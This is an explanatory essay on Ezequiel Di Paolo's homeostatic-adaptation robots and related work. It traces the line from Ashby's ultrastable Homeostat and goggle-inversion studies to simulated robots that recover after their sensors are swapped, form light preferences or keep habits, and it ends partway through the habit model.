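# Di Paolo's homeostatic adaptation robots as models of agents that generate their own values

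## Ashby's ultrastable machine and the question of whose goals a robot pursues

In 2000, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced homeostatic adaptation, a method for building simulated robots. Each robot steers by a small network of artificial neurons. A program breeds these networks over many generations, selecting for robots that do a task, such as phototaxis (moving towards a light), while keeping each neuron's activity within a set range. The connections leading into a neuron change only when its activity leaves that range. Some of the robots recovered their phototaxis after Di Paolo swapped their left and right light sensors, a disruption that neither they nor their ancestors had met. Philosophers and roboticists of the enactive school, who hold that mind grows out of the way living things keep themselves alive, cite this work as a route to artificial agents with values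 and norms of their own.

A light-seeking robot is easy to build. If its left light sensor is connected to the right wheel's motor and its right sensor to the left motor, it will turn to face a lamp and drive towards it. The person who wired the robot chose that goal, though an onlooker might say that the robot wants the light. If someone uncrosses the wires, the robot will turn away from the lamp and be no worse off. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks what could make a robot's engagement with the world meaningful for the robot itself. His approach starts from a machine that the British psychiatrist Ashby built in the late 1940s.

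### Two loops and four magnets

W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain, which he took to be a machine, comes to behave adaptively. His stock example was a kitten that, on first meeting a fire, may sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the warmth is moderate and moves when the fire flares up or dies down. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps a system's essential variables within the limits required for survival. Blood sugar is one such variable, since the tissues starve if it falls below about 0.06 per cent. The grown cat's behaviour is adaptive in this sense because it regulates the temperature of the cat's skin. Ashby refused to say that the cat had learned to respond "correctly", since that could only mean doing what the experimenter thinks it ought to do.

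The definition matters to the puzzle because it takes the standard of success from the animal's own body. It does not explain how a machine could come to behave this way without a designer working out the right connections in advance. Ashby's answer was a machine with two feedback loops.

The fast loop is ordinary behaviour. The animal acts on its surroundings, and the resulting changes affect its senses. How it reacts depends on parameters, such as the strengths of connections in its brain, which stay fixed most of the time. The slow loop runs from the surroundings through the essential variables to those parameters. It does nothing while the essential variables stay within limits. When one of them crosses a limit, the parameters jump to new values, whether or not those values will help, and the animal reacts differently. If that fails to bring the variable back within limits, the parameters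 jump again. The jumps stop once a set of values keeps the variable within limits.

Ashby called this ultrastability. He credited the zoologist Herbert Jennings with recognizing that "aimless change can lead to adaptation" as long as something rejects the bad results and keeps the good. Jennings had not explained why this selection would happen. In an ultrastable system, nothing separate has to evaluate the results, because an arrangement that fails triggers its own replacement.

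Ashby built the Homeostat to test this reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the others a current that pushed on their magnets in proportion to how far its own had swung. The size and direction of each push also depended on electrical settings. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose settings Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Whenever a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

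Ashby then took a single unit that fed back into itself and reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current which had returned the magnet to the centre now drove it away. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the first new setting worked. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth held. In a run with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second by hand, and the machine settled only after the switch had reversed the effect of the second on the first, cancelling out his change. Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot whose ailerons someone has connected backwards. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse "to the very end", while an ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until it grew large enough to trigger changes, which would continue until some setting levelled the plane.

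The method has drawbacks. The search is blind, and Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, found with a simulated Homeostat that the time to reach stability depends on the number of units and how tight their limits are. A new adaptation also does not necessarily preserve the old one. Ashby once joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The machine became unstable, searched, and found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

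A deeper difficulty is what "essential" means. Di Paolo's (2006) lecture slides on Ashby's framework, *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, pose a dilemma. If a variable is essential, how can it leave its limits without killing the system? And if the system survives, in what sense was the variable essential? Ashby gave part of an answer when he argued that, in an animal, the limits that trigger change must be narrower than the limits that kill, so that the search begins while there is still time. This works for the kitten, because a burn hurts before it is severe enough to kill. It helps little with the Homeostat, because nothing happens to the device if a magnet stays at 60 degrees, and Ashby chose the 45-degree limit himself. Williams suggests that a system which loses homeostasis undergoes "organisation death", in which the hardware carries on but the system does not survive in its current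 form. A variable can then be essential even if the hardware survives when it leaves its limits, but one has to say which form of organisation counts as the system's own.

### Goggles that reverse the world

Ashby had noticed that people can do something like what his machine did. A student using a compound microscope must push the slide further to the right to bring an object on the right into the centre. The student fumbles for a few days and then does it smoothly. Experiments with inverting goggles impose the same kind of reversal on everything a person sees.

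George Stratton began the experiments on inverted vision in the 1890s by wearing lenses that turned his view upside down. He reported that by the sixth day the world looked upright. From the late 1940s, Ivo Kohler and other experimenters at Innsbruck had people wear inverting mirrors for a week or more. Some learned to ski or ride a bicycle while wearing them.

Nobody seriously disputes that wearers recover their skills, but it is less clear whether the world comes to look the right way round to them. Several of the Innsbruck wearers described a halfway state in which an object might look upright or inverted depending on its context. In the 1990s four men in Germany wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. They walked freely by the third day and later cycled, but none of them said that upright vision had returned. When they judged from shading whether a shape bulged or sank,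 three of the four kept answering as if the picture were still upside down. Their movement did not fully recover either, since they still took about twice as long as before to copy models in toy bricks.

James Garden Taylor, a psychologist at Cape Town, took the strong side of this argument because his theory required it. He held that perception is a product of learned behaviour, so a person wearing distorting spectacles should see the world correctly when, and only when, he has learned to act correctly in it. According to the University of Cape Town's short biography, *James G Taylor M.A., DSc*, one of his subjects wore spectacles that exchanged left and right for half of each day. By the eighth day the man saw objects, including his own hands and feet, where they really were. At the end he rode a bicycle with the spectacles on and took them off mid-ride without wobbling. The result is striking,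 but the evidence for how things looked is one person's testimony, and Taylor, whose theory predicted it, gathered it himself.

In *The Behavioral Basis of Perception* (1962), Taylor explained such results by combining the psychology of conditioning with Ashby's ultrastability. Before the goggles go on, the loop between seeing and moving is stable. If the hand drifts to the left of a cup, the eye picks up the error and the arm corrects it. When the goggles exchange left and right, the same correction carries the hand further off, as with the plane with crossed ailerons. Continued failure disturbs the system and keeps changing the links between stimulus and response until acting in the reversed world is stable again. Taylor thought that the new way of seeing comes with the new links, and that no further process is needed to turn the picture round.

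Ashby's principle also makes sense of the bicycle ride. The Homeostat with the glass fibre met only one condition at a time and lost its stability when the condition changed. A man who wears goggles for half of every day alternates between two conditions, so any arrangement that suits only one will fail within hours, and the search can end only at an arrangement that suits both. Taylor had predicted that the half-day routine would speed up adaptation, which took several days less than in an earlier experiment with continuous wear.

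The theory was weak in its details. M. M. Taylor (1973), in *The Problem of Stimulus Structure in the Behavioural Theory of Perception*, admired its scope but asked whether it would work. Each retina has about a hundred million receptors, and the theory had to explain how the nervous system picks out the one link responsible for a successful action from the vast number active at the same moment. James Taylor had reduced the numbers by treating patches of colour as the units of vision and by dividing the infant into separate subsystems. M. M. Taylor objected that both moves assumed structure that the theory was supposed to explain.

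Di Paolo adopted the idea but replaced the hundred million receptors with two light sensors on a simulated robot. As his slides describe it, he treated the activity of each neuron as an essential variable. The dispute over upright vision does not affect this model, since anyone watching such a robot can observe only whether it finds the light.

### Three tools

Evolutionary robotics supplies the robot's controller. A list of numbers, the "genome", fixes the properties of a neural network. The experimenter starts with a population of random genomes, lets each one steer a robot for a while, usually in simulation, and scores its performance. The experimenter then copies the high-scoring genomes with small random mutations and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds or thousands of generations. No one designs the network's inner workings, which are often hard to decipher afterwards, but someone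 does write the scoring rule. The designer's goal is therefore still built into the procedure, though less directly than in the robot with crossed wires.

The network is usually a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that its connections can form loops, so past activity can go on influencing the present. Each neuron has an internal state *y* that changes smoothly according to an equation of this form:

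τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

Left alone, a neuron's state decays towards zero at a speed set by the time constant τ. Other neurons raise or lower it through connections of strength *w*, and *I* is input from the sensors. The S-shaped function σ converts the state, shifted by a constant bias *b*, into a firing rate between 0 and 1. A neuron on either flat end of the curve hardly responds to further input. Williams notes that this saturation can make CTRNNs difficult to evolve as robot controllers, which gives engineers a practical reason, independent of any philosophy, to keep firing rates in the middle of their range.

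In a basic CTRNN the connection strengths *w* stay fixed for the robot's whole life, but synaptic plasticity lets them change. The best-known plasticity rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both its ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in *w* is proportional to the product of the two firing rates. A stronger connection produces more joint activity, which strengthens the connection further, so anyone who uses the rule needs a way to limit this growth.

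### What would make a goal the system's own

Ashby took the essential variables as given. Enactivists ask why anything should be essential to a system at all, and their answer starts from how the system produces itself. A bacterium swimming towards food will serve as the example.

A bacterium's chemical reactions build the enzymes that make further reactions possible and the membrane that keeps these molecules together. Without the membrane, the reactions would stop. The bacterium is autonomous in the enactive sense because its processes sustain one another and would run down without the network they form. This second condition is called precariousness. A stone's parts hold together without any continuing activity, but a bacterium's enzymes break down and its membrane decays unless the network keeps replacing them. So the bacterium has something at stake, and its limits of viability follow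 from what it is rather than from a relay set by an engineer.

A bacterium in sugary water swims in short runs and tumbles at random between them. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on the whole it travels towards where there is more sugar. Sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Enactivists call this relation sense-making, in which an agent treats events as good or bad for the continuation of its own organisation or way of life.

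Autopoiesis, or self-production, is the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's name for the way a cell builds and maintains itself. In 2005 Di Paolo argued, against some enactivists, that autopoiesis is not enough for sense-making. At any moment a system either produces itself or has ceased to, so autopoiesis gives only a single norm, that whatever destroys the system is bad. It gives no grounds for calling one survivable condition better than another. A bacterium with only self-production and some capacity to withstand shortage would carry on exactly as before while its sugar ran out, until it died, and no moment before the last would count as worse for it than any other. But sense-making consists largely of such differences of degree, between scarce and plentiful or risky and safe.

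Di Paolo proposed that the missing element is adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of its viability and to turn back before it reaches them. To do this, the system must distinguish a trend towards the limits from a trend away from them, and act on the difference. A bacterium is adaptive in this sense if it changes course when its prospects worsen, well before it starves.

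Ashby's requirement that an animal's trigger points lie inside the lethal limits anticipates part of this. Di Paolo also requires that the system respond to where it is heading, as well as to a trigger point it has crossed, and that the limits be the system's own. A robot has no metabolism to set such limits, so Di Paolo defines autonomy by how processes depend on one another, whatever they are made of, and considers whether a habit might qualify.

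## Two robots that recover after their light sensors are swapped

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo built Ashby's slow feedback loop into the neurons of a simulated robot. The robot has a round body, two motors and two light sensors set well apart. Eight neurons, each connected to all the others, steer it. Each neuron follows the CTRNN equation, and its firing rate, *z* = σ(*y* + *b*), equals 0.5 when *y* + *b* is 0.

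### Connections that change only out of range

In the Homeostat, a relay closed when a magnet swung too far. Di Paolo gave this job to a function he called plastic facilitation, *p*. It is zero while a neuron's activity stays in a middle range, the homeostatic region. When the neuron fires too little or too much, *p* takes a positive or negative value, and the connections leading into that neuron begin to change. One of the rules available to evolution was a version of Hebb's:

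Δwᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ · pⱼ · zᵢ · zⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and η is the rate at which it can change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that η is 0.1, the sending neuron fires at 0.5 and the receiving neuron at 0.9. If 0.9 lay inside the region, *p* would be 0 and the connection would keep its strength however long the neurons fired together. If 0.9 lay outside it and *p* were −0.5, the connection would weaken by 0.0225 per unit of time. The genome specified a separate learning rule for each connection.

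The switch in Ashby's Homeostat jumped to an unrelated setting, while these connections change gradually in a direction set by the rule. More importantly, neither design's rule refers to lights. Whether a connection changes depends only on the activity of the neurons at its two ends, so the rule cannot correct the robot's steering directly. It can help only if bad steering also disturbs the neurons.

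### What happened after the swap

During evolution, each evaluation presented a robot with six lights, one after another. The robot scored for approaching them and for keeping its neurons inside their homeostatic regions. A network whose connections drift slowly could pass this short test and fail later, so Di Paolo ran the evolved robots through several hundred more lights and kept only those that stayed reliable. He then swapped each robot's two light sensors.

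Before the swap, a robot might turn towards whichever side is brighter. After the swap, a lamp on its left excites the sensor that used to be on its right, so it turns right and drives away. Its sensors now receive a pattern of light unlike any that occurred while it was finding lamps, and this pushes some neurons out of their regions. The connections into those neurons start to change, which alters how the robot moves and therefore its input. This continues as long as any neuron is outside its region. If the neurons can stay in their regions only while the robot is approaching lights, the changes will stop only once it is approaching them again.

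About half of the robots that had been stable over the long run recovered this way, after long periods of driving badly. Di Paolo reported similar recoveries when he drastically changed the gain of a motor or sensor, which is how strongly it amplifies its signal. None of these disruptions had occurred during evolution.

Williams notes in reviewing the model that the time a robot took to recover rose in proportion to how long it had lived before the swap. This is odd, because if a robot's connections had stopped changing once it was doing well, its network would have been the same after three hundred lights as after one hundred, and the timing of the swap should have made little difference. The correlation suggests that the connections kept drifting while the robots were doing well, so these robots were probably less settled than their behaviour implied. Williams also worried that Hebbian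 rules, which are prone to runaway growth, could drive connections to the ends of their permitted range and leave neurons stuck at full or zero firing, which is the opposite of homeostasis.

### Why the other half failed

The flaw Di Paolo emphasized most is that the score rewards phototaxis and neurons that stay in range, but does not require either to depend on the other.

Two robots can both reach all six lights while every neuron stays in its region. In one, the neurons stay there because the robot keeps approaching lights, and would leave if the lights stopped getting closer, while in the other they would stay there whatever the robot did. Evolution does not favour either robot, since both succeed at the task while they are being scored. The difference shows only after the sensors are swapped, when the second robot drives away from the light and keeps doing so because its neurons are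 still in their regions.

A robot's neurons might also leave their regions, causing its connections to change, and then settle back into range while the robot circles in the dark. The plasticity rule would then stop changing the connections, even though the robot had not recovered phototaxis. Recovery therefore requires that the loss of phototaxis push the neurons out of their regions and that only its return bring them back. Selection on six lights can produce such a robot only by luck, so one might expect a success rate of about half.

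Di Paolo had two further criticisms of the model. The first was that the network produces little of the variety a blind search needs, because its connections change along fixed paths. Once a connection reaches its maximum strength, or the network settles into a steady state, new variations may stop appearing.

His other complaint was that phototaxis is too easy, and later work made this look more serious. Williams points out that a robot can reach a lamp with a single sensor by travelling in loops that drift towards the light. Before the swap, Di Paolo's robots took a smooth path that used both sensors, but the recovered robots travelled in loops. They could reach lights again, though it isn't clear that they had adapted to *inversion* at all, because a robot that uses only one sensor can ignore the reversal. A person who learns to cycle in left-right reversing goggles has to correct for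 it.

A student named Balaam rebuilt the model in 2001 and, according to Williams, saw robots recover less often than Di Paolo had. Balaam also generated networks of the same size at random, without evolving them, and found that almost 10 per cent already steered towards light. If the connections are being shuffled and about one arrangement in ten produces phototaxis, it is not very surprising that a robot eventually finds one. Explaining why the robot then keeps that arrangement requires a real link between stability and behaviour.

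### A robot that runs on light

The other robot that Di Paolo describes gets this link from its power supply. It has no neurons and no evolutionary history. Two sensors drive two motors through simple mappings, each of which turns a sensor reading into a motor speed along a line made of straight pieces. The robot carries a battery that only light can charge. In outline, the battery level *E* follows

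τ · dE/dt = −E + L

where *L* is the charge coming in from the light and τ sets how slowly the battery responds. Whenever *E* leaves its limits, the parameters of the mappings change at random. While *E* is within limits they stay as they are.

The battery level changes slowly compared with the robot's movements. In darkness *L* is zero and the level decays exponentially, as E(t) = E(0) · exp(−t/τ). With τ at 2,500, a battery at 10 takes 2,500 × ln 5, or about 4,000 time units, to fall to 2. Each light lasts about 100 time units, so the robot could miss some 40 lights in a row before that happened. The robot therefore keeps a good mapping after one unlucky approach, but it can also go on using a useless one for a long time.

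This robot is much closer to Ashby's machine than the neural robot is, and it avoids two of the earlier faults. It cannot keep its battery charged if it never gets near a lamp, so it cannot stay internally stable while failing at the task. Its mappings also jump at random, so the search does not run out of variety.

Di Paolo ran one such robot through 20,000 lights and swapped its sensors halfway. Before the swap, the robot had found a mapping that brought it to the lights. After the swap this mapping failed, the battery level went outside its limits, and the random changes resumed until the robot found another mapping that worked. In a harder test, he swapped the sensors every time a new light appeared. The robot eventually settled on a mapping that worked with the sensors in either arrangement, as Taylor's cyclist had done.

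The alternating test works because the battery level changes slowly, so at any moment it reflects dozens of lights, half from each condition. A mapping that suits only one condition misses about half the lights, and if the rest are not enough to keep the robot alive, the search continues. The loops may also help, since a single sensor on either side of the body can guide a robot to a light.

Two problems remained because the search is random. First, there is no upper bound on how long adaptation takes. If one random mapping in ten worked, to borrow Balaam's figure for networks, the average search would need ten tries, but about 12 per cent of searches would still be running after twenty, and one in two hundred after fifty. Second, if only one mapping in a million could perform the task, the robot would in practice never recover. These problems matter for practical use. Baldini (2026), in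 *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, says most robots are confined to factories and other controlled places because they can't deal with unexpected situations. A robot that adapts after an unknown delay only partly solves that problem.

The other problem is that nothing protects an old adaptation while the robot acquires a new one. In the 20,000-light run, the robot spent 10,000 lights with its sensors in their normal places and then lost the mapping that suited them. If Di Paolo had swapped the sensors back, the robot might have had to relearn that mapping from nothing. The robot in the alternating run avoided this only because both conditions kept recurring within one battery charge. Animals do not usually have to relearn an old environment each time they learn something about a new one, so both models are missing part of the explanation.

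### Making failure unsettling

In 2008 Di Paolo and the roboticist Hiroyuki Iizuka returned to the neural robot and tried to select for the missing link between stable neurons and the task. They tested the neurons both during the task and in other circumstances, and selected networks whose neurons stayed in range during the task but went out of range otherwise. A robot whose neurons stayed in range at all times, which could get full marks in 2000, now scored badly.

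The extended model also addresses a problem that the earlier scoring had left open. A robot that has lost its lamp receives almost no input, and a small network without input typically runs down to a steady state. If that state lies inside the homeostatic regions, the connections stop changing and the robot is stranded. In the extended model, the lack of input causes plastic changes that restart the network's activity, giving the robot new movements to try. Other measures keep connections from getting stuck at their maximum strength, a loss of variety that had worried Di Paolo earlier.

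The extended networks adapted reliably to changes in the robot's body that it had never encountered, and did much better than networks selected only for the positive half of the link. This improvement supports Di Paolo's diagnosis, since a large part of the change was making failure disturb the neurons. The change also required more design work. Iizuka and Di Paolo had to specify in the score which situations should unsettle the network, whereas in the battery robot the need for light provides the link.

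### Coping without plastic connections

All of these models assume that a robot with swapped sensors needs to change its connections or its mappings. Di Paolo had already built robots that don't. In *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators* (2002), he kept the phototaxis task and left out synaptic plasticity. He made the bias *b* of each neuron, a constant in the ordinary CTRNN, follow its own equation:

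τ_b · db/dt = −(b + y)

If steady input pushes *y* up, the bias *b* falls until the two cancel and the neuron's firing rate returns to 0.5. The bias reacts more slowly than *y*, so it tends to overshoot, and the neuron oscillates around the middle of its range. Over time its average rate is always 0.5, whatever the sensors receive. The neuron cannot represent "bright on the left" by firing steadily at a high rate, because the signal disappears within about one oscillation.

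The robot still evolved a way to steer. It moves forwards, turns about three quarters of a circle on the spot, backs up in roughly the same direction, turns again and repeats. Light on the sensors shifts the timing of the oscillations, which changes the size of the turns and bends the zigzag towards the lamp.

When Di Paolo swapped the sensors of the robots with the fastest oscillations, they continued along their path undisturbed. They did the same when he removed either sensor and moved the remaining one to the middle. He tested robots from five separate evolutionary runs, each on ten series of 50 lights. Because he never saw a period of bad behaviour, he called the result robustness rather than adaptation. These robots were slower, however, than the ordinary CTRNN robots he evolved for comparison. The ordinary robots scored 0.56 on a measure that favours quick approaches, against 0.35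 for the fastest oscillators, but they depended on their sensors being in the right places. One of them relied so heavily on a single sensor that it barely performed the task without it.

Fast oscillation alone did not produce this robustness. Di Paolo also evolved robots with FitzHugh–Nagumo neurons, a standard simplified model of how a nerve cell fires, which oscillate but do not hold their average activity at a fixed level. These robots evolved to do the task about as well as the homeostatic oscillators, scoring 0.4, but kept less than 1 per cent of that performance when their sensors were swapped. The robustness also disappeared when he let the homeostatic neurons settle at different average rates. He hypothesised that a neuron forced back to the same average cannot specialise in one job, such as representing the left sensor, so there is no specialised job for the swap to disrupt.

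These robots show that a robot with fixed connections can keep seeking light after the swap, so continued light-seeking alone is no evidence that plasticity did anything useful. But because they never lose the behaviour, they don't show how a robot could lose it and get it back, which was the part of the 2000 model that resembled the people in goggles. The oscillators also keep the idea that each neuron regulates its own activity, but they drop the search.

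A later robot comes closer to adaptation proper. In *Adapting to Your Body*, Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo (2007) evolved an agent that kept up its phototaxis through large changes to its sensors, without giving it separate mechanisms for steering and for slower adaptation. When they examined the network, they found that the agent steered by different reactive behaviours depending on how its sensors were currently arranged, so something in the system was changing slowly enough to count as adaptation. They could only begin to explain how the agent moved from one behaviour to another, and even that required variables from the agent's surroundings as well as from its network.

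## A robot that forms and changes a preference

The robots that recovered from swapped sensors had only one goal, which their designer chose. A natural next step is to give a robot two possible goals and ask what would make the choice between them its own. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) begin *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* with a design that seems to answer this question and explain why they reject it.

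### An agent that follows its own instructions

The design builds on an experiment by Randall Beer, in which a simulated agent slides left and right beneath falling shapes and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It detects the shapes with a fan of sensor rays, and a CTRNN controls its movement. Di Paolo and Iizuka added an input signal that could reverse the task, so the agent had to catch circles when the signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. They also let the agent widen and narrow its fan of rays, which proved important for evolving agents that could do both tasks. The best agents followed the signal with a success rate above 85 per cent.

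At this stage the experimenter still supplies the signal, but Di Paolo and Iizuka then generated it inside the agent with a hand-designed circuit of two neurons. The circuit oscillates while nothing is in view. When a shape appears, input from the sensors stops the oscillation, and the circuit settles at a high or a low value depending on where it was in its cycle. That value becomes the signal. The agent now approaches one circle and avoids the next, which might look capricious to an observer.

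No one tells the agent what to catch, and its choice depends both on its internal state and on when and where the shape appears. Di Paolo and Iizuka wanted both influences because an agent that only reacts to its surroundings does not determine itself, and in their view neither does one in which a single part drives the rest regardless of the surroundings.

They still deny that this agent sets its own goals. They had attached the oscillator to a network that evolved without it, so they could have put it in another room and sent its signal by remote control. The agent would behave the same way, and anyone who knew about the other room would say that the agent was following orders. Spreading the circuit through the network would not help, they argue, because the mistake is to treat goal-setting as a mechanism's job. They hold that "autonomy is not a function" but a property of how a whole system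 is organised.

Taken literally, the remote-control test is too strict, since with a good enough radio link one could move any neuron of any robot into another room. The example does show a more specific fault, which is that the circuit issues instructions to the agent, but what the agent does with them has no lasting effect on the circuit. The agent could miss every diamond for a thousand trials, and the oscillator would work as before. A person's preference for a certain chair or route to work is different, because sitting in the chair or walking the route helps to form it.

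### Two ranges for two lights

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) describe their alternative in full in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*. The title refers to the philosopher Spinoza's claim that each thing strives to persevere in its being. They interpret this claim using Ashby's idea that a system is in tension when its state causes its own organisation to change, and satisfied when it does not.

Iizuka and Di Paolo define a preference as the commitment with which an agent carries out a choice, and they measure it by how much disturbance the choice survives. A preference has to last but also be able to change. They doubted that a fixed network with two stable patterns of activity, one for each goal, could manage both. Only noise could move it from one pattern to the other, so it would either switch at random or never switch. They wanted the robot's own past behaviour to contribute to the change.

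Iizuka and Di Paolo's robot has two motors and two pairs of sensors, one pair for a light of type A and the other for a light of type B. Of its ten neurons, four receive input from the sensors, two drive the motors and four are internal. Every neuron in the 2000 robot had one homeostatic region, but each internal neuron here has two, for firing rates from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85. One region is assigned to light A and the other to light B. The upper region is assigned to A in half of the internal neurons and to B in the other half, so that approaching A could not simply correspond to faster firing. Input and output neurons kept a single region, because a second would have biased the robot's senses and determined how it moved.

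The strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes, per unit of time, by

Δwᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ · zᵢ · p(zⱼ)

where *z* and η mean the same as in the 2000 model and *p* depends on the firing rate of the receiving neuron:

| Firing rate of an internal neuron | *p* | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | positive | rises towards the lower region |
| 0.15 to 0.4 | zero | none |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | negative | falls back to the lower region |
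| 0.5 to 0.6 | positive | rises towards the upper region |
| 0.6 to 0.85 | zero | none |
| 0.85 to 1 | negative | falls back to the upper region |

Suppose, for illustration, that η is 0.5, the sending neuron fires at 0.6 and the receiving neuron fires at 0.45, where *p* is −0.4. The connection changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.12 per unit of time, and the receiving neuron's firing rate drifts down towards 0.4. If the receiving neuron fired at 0.55 instead, where *p* is +0.4, the connection would change by +0.12 per unit of time and the rate would drift up towards 0.6. A small difference in activity near the midpoint can therefore determine which region a neuron ends up in.

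Evolution had to connect the regions to behaviour. Each robot met light A alone, light B alone, and both together with one of them flickering at random. When both were present it had to approach the steady one, which selected for robots that could ignore a distraction. The score for each presentation was

F = (F_D + F_P) · F_H

F_D is the proportion by which the robot reduced its distance to the target, and F_P is the proportion of time it spent near the target. To calculate F_H, Iizuka and Di Paolo scored each neuron at every time step, giving 1 if it was in the target light's region, 0 if it was in the other light's region and 0.5 if it was anywhere else, then averaged the scores over neurons and time. A robot whose internal neurons stayed in the same regions for both lights would have a lower F_H.

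### Testing the preference

Robots that could approach either light evolved easily. Robots whose neurons also stayed in the matching regions were harder to evolve, and Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one successful agent. It could approach more than 100 lights of type A in a row with its neurons in the region for A, but when it approached B, one or two of its four internal neurons sometimes stayed in the region for A.

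The main test presented both steady lights together, which had never happened during evolution. After a detour at the start, while its connections settled, the robot went to one light or the other and never stalled between them. It approached B for about the first 25 presentations, then A for about 35, and switched four times in 100. Choosing at random each time would have produced about 50 switches.

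Iizuka and Di Paolo then replayed the sequence and froze the connections after the 20th or the 50th presentation. Both times the robot kept approaching the same light until the end of the run, whereas with plasticity on it had later switched lights.

In further tests, the lights changed while the robot was on its way to A. If A and B swapped places early in the approach, the robot turned and followed A to its new position. If they swapped late, B was now so close that it was too strong a stimulus, and the robot stayed with it. In another version, A vanished and B stayed in place. For most timings of the disappearance, the robot did not approach B, even though it was now the only light. Distance and direction were not the obstacle, because the robot did find A when A took B's place and B vanished. Evolution had rewarded the robot for approaching any single light it met, so ignoring B was a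 mistake by that standard, but it is also the best evidence that something in the robot's own state was sustaining the preference.

How often the robot switched preference also depended heavily on where the lights appeared. Over 100 runs with each new pair of lights in random positions, it switched an average of 1.16 times per 100 trials, counting only preferences that lasted more than three visits. The average fell to 0.25 when each pair appeared at the same distance and angles from the robot, and to 0.039 when the lights never moved.

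Judging by these averages, the run that Iizuka and Di Paolo studied closely, with its four switches, had more than most. If switches came at random at the normal rate, about four in ten stretches of 80 trials would contain none, so the freezing test is informative only because it replayed a sequence in which the robot was known to switch. The averages also suggest that nearly four fifths of the switches depended on the random placement of the lights, which is a little awkward given the complaint that a fixed network could switch only by chance. Unlike a fixed network, though, this robot can switch in response to a placement at one time and be unaffected by the same placement at another, depending on what it has been doing.

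To measure how committed the robot was to one light, Iizuka and Di Paolo saved the complete state of its network and body at a chosen point in the run. They restarted it from that state many times, each time with the lights at different angles, and recorded where it went. They called the robot committed if it reached the same light almost wherever the lights were, and open if the outcome depended on the angles. After 20 presentations the robot went to light B from practically every arrangement, and after 50 it nearly always went to light A. After 25 and after 95 the result depended on where the lights were.

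The measure shows when the robot could still have gone to either light, which a list of its choices would not. For some time after switching to A, the robot kept going to A in the original run, but when restarted from those states it went to each light about half the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka compare this alternation between commitment and openness with everyday life. Someone absorbed in a job ignores the noises outside, but someone looking idly round the desk after putting down a page may hear a car horn, glance out of the window, notice the state of the garden and go out to work on it. They add that artificial evolution tends to remove this openness because it favours robots that nothing can distract.

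All of these results come from one robot, and Iizuka and Di Paolo had not yet run the comparisons that would show what plasticity contributed. They planned to test networks with fixed connections, both with and without homeostasis. They expected the lights' positions to determine the behaviour of the networks without homeostasis, and found it hard to predict how those with homeostasis would behave. Fixed connections are a plausible alternative to plasticity, because the robot that Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo evolved in the same year could switch between ways of steering without a separate mechanism for slow change. The preference model shows that two homeostatic regions can produce a lasting but changeable preference, but not whether something simpler could also produce one.

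Researchers have also applied the mechanism to developmental psychology. If a toy has been in one place several times and an adult then hides it somewhere else in full view, infants of about 7 to 12 months often reach for the old place. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who described this "A-not-B" error, thought such infants do not yet grasp that objects go on existing independently of them. Others attribute the error to a kind of memory in the movement itself. Wood and Di Paolo built agents with two homeostatic regions, one for each option, and Iizuka and Di Paolo report that these agents reproduced both the infants' errors and the way these disappear with age. This shows that the pattern of errors can arise from persistence in a way of moving, though it doesn't settle what happens in infants.

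### Behaviour that reinforces itself

Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledged their model's main limit, which was that the robot could only switch among "externally-provided goals". They had placed the two regions themselves, and evolution had tied each one to a light. A robot that created its own goals would have to form such regions through its own activity. Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019) later cited this line of work as an example of agents that can establish their own habits. That description is generous, since design and evolution had already fixed the two things this robot could come to prefer.

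Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, tried to do without regions set in advance. They compare their model to a path across a field. People walk where the grass is thin, and their walking keeps it thin. The model has no neurons or fitness score. Its controller works directly on the robot's sensor and motor readings, which together define a point in a space with one dimension, scaled from 0 to 1, for each sensor and motor.

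As the robot moves through this space, the controller creates records called nodes. Each node stores a point, the speed and direction in which the readings were changing there, and a weight. When the readings later come near that point, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and pulls them towards the recorded state. The controller averages these influences, and nodes that are closer or have higher weights count more. A new node takes effect only after 10 time units, because otherwise the robot's latest movement would have far more influence than its older ones.

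The weight *w* of a node follows

dw/dt = −1 + 10 · d

where *d* is 1 when the robot's readings match the node's point and falls quickly towards 0 as they move away. While the robot is elsewhere the weight drops by 1 per unit of time, and while the robot is at the node's point it rises by 9. To hold steady, *d* must average 0.1, as it would if the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly there. With Egbert and Barandiaran's settings, a node that the robot never revisits has only about 15 per cent of its original pull after 1,000 time units. A pattern of behaviour therefore lasts if it keeps bringing the robot back to the situations that produce it.

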